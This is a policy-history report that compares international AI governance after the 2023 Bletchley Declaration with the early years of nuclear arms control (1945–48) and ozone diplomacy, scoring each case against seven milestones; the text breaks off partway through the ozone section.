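# AI Governance After Three Years, Compared with the First Years of Nuclear, Ozone and Climate Diplomacy

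## The question and the method of scoring

On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted a declaration on the most capable AI systems. It warned that these systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and said that governments should address the danger together. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the declaration, which had no legal force, as a statement of intent. The third year since then ends on 1 November 2026, and opinions differ on whether states have done much or little in that time.

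This report compares AI diplomacy with earlier efforts on nuclear weapons, the thinning of the ozone layer, and climate change. In each earlier case, governments recognised a shared danger on a documented date, then spent years trying to agree on rules. All three efforts ended in binding treaties, so they are not a random sample of the problems diplomats have taken up. Compared with them, AI diplomacy could turn out to be normal, unusually weak, or faster.

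### Three answers

The weak verdict has the most explicit defenders. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, that international AI governance is at risk of failure because the politics and economics of AI make binding, enforceable coordination close to impossible. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, compares AI with ozone and climate change. He cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone as evidence that states can act swiftly, and climate change as evidence that they can find action difficult even when the science is fairly clear. On AI he sees no consensus and "even less willingness to act in a coordinated manner".

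Ian Bremmer, a political-risk analyst, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, took the opposite view in the Taipei Times (2024). They wrote that AI had spurred "one of the fastest and most robust policy responses in living memory", and contrasted this with the initial response to climate change, which fell flat. Their evidence was that the United Nations went from convening an advisory body on AI to adopting the Global Digital Compact in about a year. The compact, an agreement on digital governance, took up several of the body's recommendations, including an international scientific panel. Bremmer and Schaake had been rapporteurs of the advisory body, so they were praising work they had contributed to. Chesterman, the body's principal researcher, reached a gloomier conclusion.

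According to Khaleej Times' *UAE: Nations may soon need 'ministries for future'*, Bremmer also told a meeting in Abu Dhabi that no major government is moving fast enough, and that AI does not give them the decades they had to respond to climate change. This is compatible with his earlier statement, because a response can be faster than every precedent and still lag behind the technology.

No one clearly argues that the pace of AI governance is normal, which is a little surprising, since diplomats could naturally defend it that way. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), comes closest in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, where she points out that states needed more than a decade after the Second World War to build the agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly notes that states developed the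 nuclear institutions over many decades, and it expects no immediate leap to strong safeguards on AI. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in an essay about cyberspace on the site of Harvard's Belfer Center, wrote that societies take time to learn how to handle a disruptive technology, and that two decades passed between Hiroshima and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests. Together these sources make a respectable case for patience, but none of them applies it to AI's first three years.

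Much of the disagreement is over what to count. Bremmer and Schaake count new bodies and agreed texts, while Wilkinson and colleagues count enforceable constraints. Wilkinson and colleagues grant that activity has accelerated, but object that most of it stops at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Both sides could be right about the same three years, and a single score would hide that possibility. A milestone profile is better because it lists which of seven kinds of achievement a case had reached by a given date, without combining them into a total.

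### Regimes, declarations and treaties

Scholars of international relations use the word regime for the rules, institutions and shared expectations by which states govern one international problem. A regime need not have a single central organisation, and the one for AI almost certainly will not. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for one global institution had faded in less than a year, and that many now expected overlapping institutions for particular uses and effects of the technology. Scholars call such a set of institutions a regime complex. The scoring therefore counts achievements from any institution, whether the UN, a regional organisation or a club of rich states.

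Most of what states agree on is not law. A declaration records what governments think or intend, and a government that ignores it risks embarrassment at most. Lawyers call such texts soft law. *Tutti i rinvii di un governo globale delle ia* (2026), in the Italian weekly Internazionale, defines soft law as shared principles with no binding legal force and no conventional sanctions. The value of such texts is disputed. The article praises the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021, but concludes that its voluntary character leaves it with no force. Chesterman is more patient with soft law than with AI diplomacy as a whole. He notes that human rights norms grew from a conscious decision to start with shallow commitments that had many adherents.

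A treaty is different because a state that breaks one is in breach of international law. It becomes law in steps:

- *Adoption*: the negotiators agree on the wording.
- *Signature*: governments endorse the text, without yet binding themselves to carry it out.
- *Ratification*: each state accepts the treaty as binding, often after a vote in its parliament.
- *Entry into force*: the treaty becomes law between the states that have ratified it, usually once their number reaches a threshold in the text.

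The gaps between these steps can be long, but the IAEA was set up quickly. States approved its statute in October 1956 and the agency came into being nine months later, in July 1957, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. Environmental negotiators have often divided the work between two kinds of treaty. A framework convention sets aims and requires regular meetings and reporting. A later protocol under the convention usually contains the specific limits.

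### When the clock starts

Existing comparisons start from whatever date is convenient. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, counts from emergence to arms control, which it dates from 1942 to 1968 for nuclear weapons and from 1925 to 1993 for chemical weapons. It starts AI around 2012, with modern deep learning. Nye counts from Hiroshima to the test-ban treaty of 1963, and Röhrlich from the end of the war to the founding of the IAEA. The nuclear case therefore took twenty-six, eighteen or twelve years, depending on the comparison. An invention is also a poor starting point for judging diplomacy, because governments can hardly be late in responding to a danger that nobody has yet raised with them.

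A fairer rule is to start each case on the date of the first document in which the governments that matter most to the problem jointly call it a danger needing international action. The comparison then covers the next three years.

| Problem | Starting document | Starting date | Window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Agreed Declaration of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada | 15 November 1945 | 15 November 1948 |
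| Ozone depletion | Plan of action from the UN Environment Programme's ozone meeting | March 1977 | March 1980 |
| Climate change | UN General Assembly resolution 43/53 | 6 December 1988 | 6 December 1991 |
| Advanced AI | Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 1 November 2026 |

The four documents do not fit equally well. The three governments of 1945 were the ones that mattered because they had built the bomb together during the war, but the Soviet Union was not among them. The ozone document fits least well because it was written by experts whom governments had chosen and dealt mainly with research. Resolution 43/53 came from the whole General Assembly. The Bletchley Declaration fits best because its list of countries includes both leading AI powers and it plainly names a danger.

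The rule leaves out a good deal of earlier work on AI. Internazionale traces that work back to April 2016, when Japan proposed shared principles for AI research at a meeting of G7 telecommunications ministers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, issued the first intergovernmental standard in May 2019, and the G20 followed at Osaka with the agreement of both the United States and China. UNESCO's recommendation had the support of 193 member states. Osaka had enough participation to qualify, but the rule excludes all these texts because they set out principles for using AI well and did not single out the most capable systems as a danger for states to address jointly. Other starting dates are defensible in all four cases.

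Counting this way changes some familiar judgements. The Montreal Protocol, Chesterman's example of swift action, dates from September 1987, ten and a half years after the ozone meeting, and looks fast only if the count starts much later.

### The seven milestones

This report scores only results, so even an early and admirable proposal earns no mark until other states adopt it. *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, recalls with some admiration one such proposal, the United States' call for UN control of nuclear resources less than a year after Hiroshima.

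The lowest milestone is a *joint declaration*, a text in which governments together name the danger and call for international action. All four cases have one on the first day because the starting-date rule requires it, so this milestone does not distinguish them and is useful only when other negotiations are added to the comparison. In doubtful cases, a text counts if governments, or experts they sent for the purpose, adopted it. An open letter from scientists or a pledge by companies does not count.

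A *standing body* is an international institution with a continuing task on this problem. It must be due to meet again without a new decision to convene it. A commission with a secretariat and a schedule passes this test, but a series of summits fails, however many have taken place, if each one depends on another country volunteering to host. A body whose members are deadlocked still passes, because the test covers only whether the body exists. Later items on the list cover whether it achieves anything.

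A *shared scientific assessment* requires a published report on the danger that states jointly commissioned. Bremmer and Schaake explain that governments can argue about policy more usefully once they have a common understanding of the technology and its risks, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave them on climate. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, as Secretary-General António Guterres told them in remarks that the United Nations published, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Either arrangement qualifies as long as a government that dislikes the findings cannot easily dismiss the report as a rival's work, which is the case if experts from the rival camps wrote it under a common commission. A preliminary report qualifies if it contains findings and not merely a plan of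 work. The AI panel's preliminary report meets this condition because, according to Dickinson (2026) in *AI explained*, a UN News article, it concluded that the rules for safe use are struggling to keep pace with the technology.

States reach a *negotiating mandate* when they formally decide to start drafting a binding agreement. The decision has to name a binding text as the intended product and assign someone to write it. Diplomats also make decisions that resemble a mandate but don't qualify, such as instructions to hold a dialogue, explore options or consider elements. Talks can continue for years without a mandate. Chesterman describes a group of government experts on autonomous weapons that has met annually since 2017 without a clear instruction to produce a treaty, and is still stuck on definitions.

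A *binding framework* is a treaty that sets aims, meetings and reporting duties, with or without specific limits. The usual doubt is whether a text is a treaty at all, since a declaration can sound just as solemn. A text counts as a treaty if it provides for states to ratify it. This report dates both frameworks and limits from adoption, with entry into force noted alongside, because negotiators have finished by then and parliaments can take years to ratify. This gives every case an earlier date than entry into force would.

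*Binding limits* are treaty duties specific enough that an outsider could describe in advance what would plainly violate them. Bans, numerical ceilings and dated deadlines qualify, but a duty to take appropriate measures does not. One treaty can contain both kinds of duty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains, states that had tested nuclear weapons undertook not to share the technology, and the others undertook not to acquire the weapons. Both of these duties are binding limits. The nuclear states also promised to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, but that promise is not a binding limit, and governments have argued ever since about what would breach it.

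*Working verification* comes last and is the hardest to reach. Verification is how parties check that others keep an agreement. It counts as working only if someone outside the state under scrutiny has the authority to question its conduct or figures and has used that authority. On-site inspections easily meet this test. Compulsory reports meet it only if another party or a common body examines them and can challenge them. Verification has its own entry, separate from limits, because a treaty can have limits without effective verification, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did at first.

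One objection is that the whole list resembles a treaty regime, particularly the nuclear one. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the nuclear regime is unprecedented and rests on control of scarce materials for which AI has no equivalent, so using it as a model inflates expectations. They would prefer that standards bodies and sector agencies govern AI, as they do civil aviation and telecommunications. If they are right about where AI governance will happen, a milestone profile will miss part of it. But better product standards would not answer the concern governments raised at Bletchley, where they named a danger from the most capable systems and called for joint action against it. Including ozone and climate in the comparison also partly addresses the objection, since neither regime began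 as a cartel over scarce materials.

### Inherited work and absent powers

Every milestone has two further entries. The first marks an inherited achievement, meaning one that states completed inside the window but that had begun before the starting date. Judging by completion dates alone would give too much credit to whoever was in office at the time. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, after the Bletchley summit, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. (The Act does not count as a milestone in any case, because it is the law of one bloc.) The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, also came from a committee that was at work before the summit. Climate diplomacy has a similar example, since the IPCC held its first session a few weeks before resolution 43/53.

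A doubtful case counts as inherited only if a formal decision to create that particular body or draft that particular text came before the starting date. Earlier discussion is not enough. Canada and France called for a scientific panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, in 2018, but that proposal does not make every later panel inherited. An inherited achievement stays in the profile, marked as inherited, because the states did finish it, but it is weak evidence of how fast they respond to a danger once they have named it.

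Countries give up little when they make an agreement about a technology they do not have. The second entry therefore records which of the states that control the technology took part, at what stage they joined, and which stayed away. For nuclear weapons in 1945, these states were the United States and its two wartime partners, soon followed by the Soviet Union. For ozone they were the main producers of the chemicals, and for climate the largest emitters. For AI they are the United States and China, which together outspend the rest of the world, as Wilkinson and colleagues note.

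In the autumn of 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* observes that the United States, China and India did not sign. By the tests above, the call counts as a joint declaration with both controlling states absent. UNESCO's recommendation had the support of nearly every country but not the United States, which was outside the organisation at the time. Breadth of support is separate from the participation of controlling states, and the fair complaint that most countries have no part in AI governance concerns breadth. Absence does not always ruin an agreement, since France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at first.

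This rule fits AI less well than the older cases, because private companies hold so much of the technology. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) propose that governments make companies parties to international agreements, and concede that this may be unprecedented. Chesterman thinks a few firms now make the most important decisions (what to build, how quickly, when to release it). He also points to American export controls on advanced chips as evidence that states can still constrain those firms when they want to. The entry therefore follows states, because only they can ratify a treaty, and a firm can drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient. The accord that technology chiefs agreed with President Trump in September 2026 does not count as a milestone, because it is voluntary and confined to one country.

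### Why three years

We compare the first three years of each case because AI diplomacy has had three years. The cutoff is otherwise arbitrary, and the dates of actual agreements suggest that elapsed time has little to do with when states reach them. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, recalls that a ruinous naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War despite every good argument for stopping it. The Washington Naval Treaty came in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need of more ships. An assessment in late 1921 would have found no binding limits, a few months before one of the century's better-known arms treaties.

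Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar point about shocks. Agreement on nuclear safety norms followed the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and new international rules for banks followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. If regimes depend on crises and shifts of interest, an empty profile after three years is little evidence of what will exist by year five. Three-year profiles still allow a like-for-like comparison, but they are not forecasts, and a short window favours declarations and committees because they are quick to produce.

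## Nuclear weapons from November 1945 to November 1948

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs, and for the next four years no other country had the weapon. Scientists had already warned that an arms race would follow. Many of them favoured what was then called international control, in which an international agreement or organisation would govern the bombs and the science and materials behind them. The American government adopted this idea as policy within months of the bombings, but it had failed by the end of 1948.

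### The first ten weeks

President Truman read the Agreed Declaration to reporters at the White House on 15 November 1945, with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada beside him. According to the transcript published by the Truman Library, the three leaders acknowledged that there could be no adequate military defence against the new weapon and that no nation could keep a monopoly of it. They offered to share basic science with any country that would do the same, but would withhold the details of industrial production until there were enforceable safeguards, because much the same methods could produce either power or bombs.

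Their main proposal was a UN commission to recommend how countries could exchange basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protect states that complied from states that cheated. The commission would work in stages, and success at each stage would create the confidence needed for the next. The leaders suggested beginning with exchanges of scientists and then surveying raw materials. They did not say at which stage the United States would give up its bombs.

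*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that American officials were already arguing about the stages. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, gave Secretary of State James Byrnes a plan in which the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful use in the last stage. A State Department committee then loosened the plan so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. When Byrnes put the American proposal to the Soviet government in December, he left out key passages on the stages. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

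Byrnes met the Soviet and British foreign ministers, Vyacheslav Molotov and Ernest Bevin, in Moscow from 16 to 26 December 1945. Their communiqué, which survives in a cable of 28 December at Japan's National Diet Library, contains a complete draft resolution for the UN, with the declaration's four tasks and the sentence on stages almost unchanged. According to the State Department's minutes of 23 December, Byrnes accepted one important Soviet amendment, that the commission report to the Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there, so it could join the commission knowing that it could block the results.

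Britain submitted the draft resolution to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission on 6 January 1946 on behalf of six governments, according to the United Nations record of the debate. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 January, seventy days after the three-power statement, as its first resolution, 1(I), *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*. The Assembly's voting summary lists 47 votes in favour and none against, with 4 of the 51 members not voting. The Soviet delegate welcomed the resolution as the UN's first important joint act for peace, according to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand. The commission had twelve members, the eleven states on the Security Council plus Canada.

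### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Without waiting for the Assembly, Byrnes appointed a committee on 7 January to work out what the United States should propose. It was led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, and by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led its technical advisers. The committee sent Byrnes its findings, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), with a letter dated 17 March.

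The advisers thought a treaty banning the bomb, with inspectors to police it, would not be enough. If countries kept their own uranium mines and plants, inspectors would have to detect a government secretly diverting material from lawful work. The report therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the mines, the refineries and every plant that made material usable in bombs. Governments could do safe work under licence, including running power stations on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it unusable in weapons. People then believed this treatment was technically possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it was not. Any government that operated its own dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, even if it diverted nothing to weapons.

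The advisers also wanted the Authority's plants spread among countries in a strategic balance, so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed and countries seized the plants on their own soil. The timing they proposed was less even-handed, because the United States would hand over information, plants and finally bombs in stages. The CIA's copy of the report describes at least four points at which the United States would disclose information. The report gave no date for an end to American bomb production.

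The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also did not specify how to deal with a state that broke the rules. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. The next American negotiator was eager to fill this gap.

### Baruch's plan, step by step

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch had no wish to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he revised it. He presented the result on 14 June 1946, at the commission's first meeting. In the text of his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the scheme runs roughly as follows:

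1. States agree a charter for an international Atomic Development Authority. One of its earliest jobs is to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
2. The Authority owns or manages every activity that is dangerous to world security. It alone may do research on atomic explosives. It licenses and inspects everything else.
3. Its inspectors have free access. Their work is easier because nobody else may lawfully run a dangerous plant, so any such plant they find is a clear warning.
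4. States fix penalties in advance for specified offences, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No state can use its Security Council veto to escape them.
5. When all of this is working, the manufacture of bombs stops, and states dispose of existing ones under the terms of the treaty.

The first three steps came largely from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, though Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He added the fourth himself. He called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", arguing that a country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing but could do it in twelve months or less if it seized an Authority plant. A veto would protect the offender during that time.

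The United States would largely judge for itself whether the condition in the fifth step had been met. Baruch offered to give up the bomb once an "adequate" system was in effective operation, subject to American constitutional processes. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) similarly describes a commitment to eliminate the American stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

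### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a short draft treaty. The United Nations catalogue lists it as a draft convention to prohibit the production and use of atomic weapons, presented on 19 June 1946. Parties would destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months, they would pass laws with severe penalties for violations, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Two committees under the Security Council would handle information exchange and compliance.

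| | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Soviet proposal, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Create the Authority and survey raw materials | Ban atomic weapons by treaty |
| Existing bombs | Disposed of after control is working | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Owned or managed by the Authority | Left in national hands |
| Inspection | By the Authority, with free access | Left to a committee under the Security Council |
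| Punishment | International, with no veto | National law, with the Council's veto intact |

In August Gromyko told the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from the time. One of his scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, thought this a weak position. He wrote to Molotov in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the very idea of verification, according to the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020). Holloway also discusses cables from Stalin's files, which show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, to sit within the Security Council system.

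### Why the order mattered

By late 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a ban on nuclear weapons, a control system and inspection. Neither could accept the position it would be in if the other withdrew partway through.

Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would first reveal where its uranium was and how far its scientists had got. It could not take that information back if the United States then declared the control system inadequate. The United States would still have its bombs and would know far more about where to aim them. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its raw materials, and that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States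 decided whether to continue the game. The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

Gromyko's sequence put the risk on the United States, which would destroy its bombs within three months and then rely on inspection arrangements that did not yet exist. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash effort to build the bomb, and that secret programme would continue in the meantime. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that American officials saw Soviet troops in Europe as a threat and would not surrender the atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

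A compromise would have had to make both sides equally safe at every intermediate stage, which was very hard when only one side had the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a geographical balance of plants for this purpose, but the balance covered only the plants the Authority would one day own. The United States would have kept its existing bombs until the last stage.

Baruch thought the veto was the main issue, and much of the public argument was about it. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann were unconvinced. If a great power broke the treaty, they argued, cooperation in the UN would collapse whatever the voting rules, and the remaining sanction would be the threat of war, which no veto could prevent. Their argument seems right, and it suggests that Baruch spent his effort on a clause of little strategic value. According to OSTI, the Soviet Union explained its abstention in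 December by objecting that Baruch's proposal did not prohibit the bomb, which also supports the view that order mattered more.

### The vote and the deadlock

On 5 December 1946 Baruch asked the commission to include his proposals in its report, which was due to the Security Council by the end of the year. The draft findings are in a telegram from Gromyko to Moscow, which the Wilson Center published with the date 19 December. According to the draft, any system had to outlaw the weapon, but a treaty that did only that could not ensure peaceful use or protect states that complied. On 14 December, before the vote, a General Assembly committee unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments that contained most of the wording Molotov wanted.

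The commission approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone involved understood the abstentions as a warning that the Soviet Union would veto the report in the Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment and OSTI date the vote to 31 December 1946, while an American government chronology on the site of the human-rights group ICAAD gives 30 December and mentions only the Soviet abstention. The chronology also dates Gromyko's proposal to July, a month late. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, which had only eleven members, too few for ten votes and two abstentions.

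The report was therefore a majority plan that lacked the support of the Soviet Union, the country whose agreement it most needed. OSTI's historians consider it to have been a dead letter by early 1947. The Security Council asked for a second report in March, the Soviet Union submitted further proposals on 11 June, and the commission produced a more detailed version of the majority's plan in September, but the two sides were no closer to agreement.

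In May 1948, after almost two years of work, the commission reported an impasse and recommended suspending its negotiations. In a statement from about that time in the United Nations record, the Soviet delegation tried to explain the failure and described the commission's task as prohibiting atomic weapons and establishing control, in that order. Resolution 1(I) reverses the order, listing control second and the elimination of weapons third.

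When the General Assembly took up the matter that autumn, the Soviet delegation now proposed that a treaty banning the weapons and a treaty on control take effect at the same time. This was a concession on the order of the two treaties, but it left ownership, inspection and the veto unresolved, and the majority did not accept it. On 4 November 1948 the Assembly instead adopted resolution 191 (III) by a large majority, with the Soviet Union and its allies opposed. The Assembly endorsed the majority plan, expressed concern at the impasse, and told the commission to resume its sessions. It also asked the commission's six sponsoring governments, including the Soviet Union, to consult on whether any basis for agreement existed.

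Holloway's documents include instructions drafted for the Soviet delegation that month on a proposal for quotas on each country's atomic production. The Soviet position was that quotas were useless unless states first prohibited the weapons.

### Could they have agreed?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing any one of them would not have saved the talks. One cause was the problem of stages, and another was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed enough to frighten Moscow. They also think support in Washington was weaker than the official plan suggested. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years, wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army, and did not worry much about an arms race. They argue that by the middle of 1946, soon after Baruch presented the plan, the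 administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

Holloway reaches a similar judgement from the Soviet side. His documents show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, exchanging cables over single clauses. He warns that this is not evidence that they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin wanted the bomb and also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from having it first, so a coherent counterproposal was worth making even if it led to no agreement. Holloway quotes Gromyko, who recalled forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb and knew Truman would not give up his.

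Historians disagree more about whether the United States was sincere. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite for the harshest view, suspects Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study from the time of the first US-Soviet strategic arms agreements, calls it an early and serious attempt at control. Both descriptions could fit, because the people behind American policy wanted different things. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed in it, whereas Baruch and his team would accept only a deal in which the United States gave up very little.

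There is also a dispute over how different the world would have had to be for a bargain to succeed. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet policy, has speculated that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe include this among their distant counterfactuals, alongside a less expansionist Soviet Union and a rough parity of military power, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to reach. They doubt that better-informed policymaking or a more tactful negotiator would have been enough.

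The pessimists have the stronger case. Gromyko's recollection is weak evidence, because he was a retired diplomat with a reputation to protect, and Zaidi and Dafoe concede that historical work on the Soviet side is thin. But Stalin's crash programme began three months before the Agreed Declaration, and the negotiations neither slowed it nor stopped American production. Neither government was ready to risk its own weapons programme for the talks. This judgement applies to 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and does not show that no agreement on them was possible later.

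### The profile after three years

| Milestone | Position on 15 November 1948 |
|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Reached on 15 November 1945 |
| Standing body | Reached on 24 January 1946 |
| Shared scientific assessment | Reached in September 1946, on a generous reading |
| Negotiating mandate | Not reached |
| Binding framework | Not reached |
| Binding limits | Not reached |
| Working verification | Not reached |

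Two of these entries are debatable. One is the scientific assessment, a report by the commission's Scientific and Technical Committee. The committee found no basis in the available scientific facts for supposing that effective control was technically impossible. This finding was more about control than about the danger of atomic weapons, but to reach it the committee had to trace the production of atomic material from the mine onwards and see where a country could divert it. The report counts as a scientific assessment because states commissioned it jointly and both Soviet and American experts accepted it.

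The UN came close to issuing a mandate to draft a treaty in this period, but did not. Resolution 1(I) told the commission to make "specific proposals", not to draft a treaty. The armaments resolution of December 1946 came closer by urging the Security Council to speed up its consideration of draft conventions, but it did not assign anyone to write them. The Soviet draft treaty does not count as a mandate because it was one government's proposal.

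The commission meets the test for a standing body because, eleven days before the period ended, the General Assembly told it to resume work. None of the achievements was inherited from earlier diplomacy. The Soviet Union was absent from the opening declaration but helped draft the commission's mandate within six weeks, so all the states that mattered most had seats from the first meeting.

The later history is much longer:

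- *August 1949*: the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, which ends the American monopoly.
- *1952*: the UN dissolves the Atomic Energy Commission, as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, recalls.
- *July 1957*: the International Atomic Energy Agency comes into being. It promotes peaceful uses and inspects some civilian facilities, but it does not own the world's uranium or its dangerous plants.
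- *August 1963*: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It enters into force in October.
- *July 1968*: the Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature. It enters into force in March 1970.

The agency came almost twelve years after the Agreed Declaration, the test ban almost eighteen and the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than twenty-two. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to well over 10,000 by the time of the test ban. None of the three agreements required either country to give up a weapon it already had.

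## The ozone layer from 1977 to 1980, and the treaties of 1985 and 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They do not burn and are not poisonous, so manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foam. They are also very stable, which makes them dangerous to the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift upwards unchanged until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen. The chlorine then loses that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react with more ozone, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

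Within months, in November 1974, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the American government to act on the hypothesis, while DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, called the evidence speculative. According to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis in September 1976 but advised against regulating yet. Two federal agencies still proposed phasing out CFC sprays the next month.

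### A plan for research

In 1976 the Governing Council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which is made up of governments, decided to hold a meeting of experts on the ozone layer. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, lists their instructions in his preface to UNEP's *Ozone Layer* (1979). The experts were to review the subject, identify current and planned work, and agree how to divide up the research and the collection of industrial data, but the instructions did not cover limits on CFCs.

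Experts from 32 countries met in Washington from 1 to 9 March 1977 and adopted the World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, from the American atmospheric agency NOAA, describes it as a 21-point research plan. UNEP reprinted the text as *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981). In it, the experts agreed that the aircraft then in use did little harm, but called continued CFC emissions at 1973 levels or higher "a matter of concern". They assigned atmospheric measurements to the World Meteorological Organization, skin cancer to the World Health Organization, and crops and fisheries to the Food and Agriculture Organization. They wanted better ways to compare the cost of controls with the cost of the damage.

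According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977), the experts did not discuss action to control emissions, although they thought it desirable to investigate possible methods. The joint action the World Plan called for was therefore research.

The plan led to a standing body, the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, which UNEP's Governing Council set up on 25 May 1977. Its first meeting, the subject of Munn's 1978 report *First Meeting of the UNEP Coordinating Committee on the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, took place on 1–3 November 1977 at the meteorological organization's headquarters. The members included UN agencies, scientific bodies, countries with large research programmes, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an industry group that supplied the production figures scientists used in their models.

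By its third session, in Paris in November 1979, the committee had a fairly settled view, set out in UNEP's *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980). It expected the world to eventually lose about 15 per cent of its ozone if CFC releases continued at the current rate. The models implied that about 2 per cent had already gone, but nobody had observed a man-made trend, and the monitoring network could not detect one smaller than 3 to 6 per cent. In the middle latitudes, a 1 per cent loss of ozone meant roughly 2 per cent more damaging ultraviolet light. American studies linked each 1 per cent increase in that light to about 2 per cent more cases of the more common, less dangerous skin cancers.

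Delegates from the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the main Western European producers differed over how far to trust the 15 per cent figure, but they still issued a common estimate. On policy, they recommended only that policymakers consider the findings and take whatever action seemed appropriate.

### Spray cans first

Some governments had not waited for the committee. In March 1978 three American agencies ordered an end to non-essential CFC sprays. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), a press release from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives three steps:

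- *15 October 1978*: manufacturers stop making CFCs for most sprays.
- *15 December 1978*: companies stop making the sprays.
- *15 April 1979*: companies stop shipping existing stocks between states.

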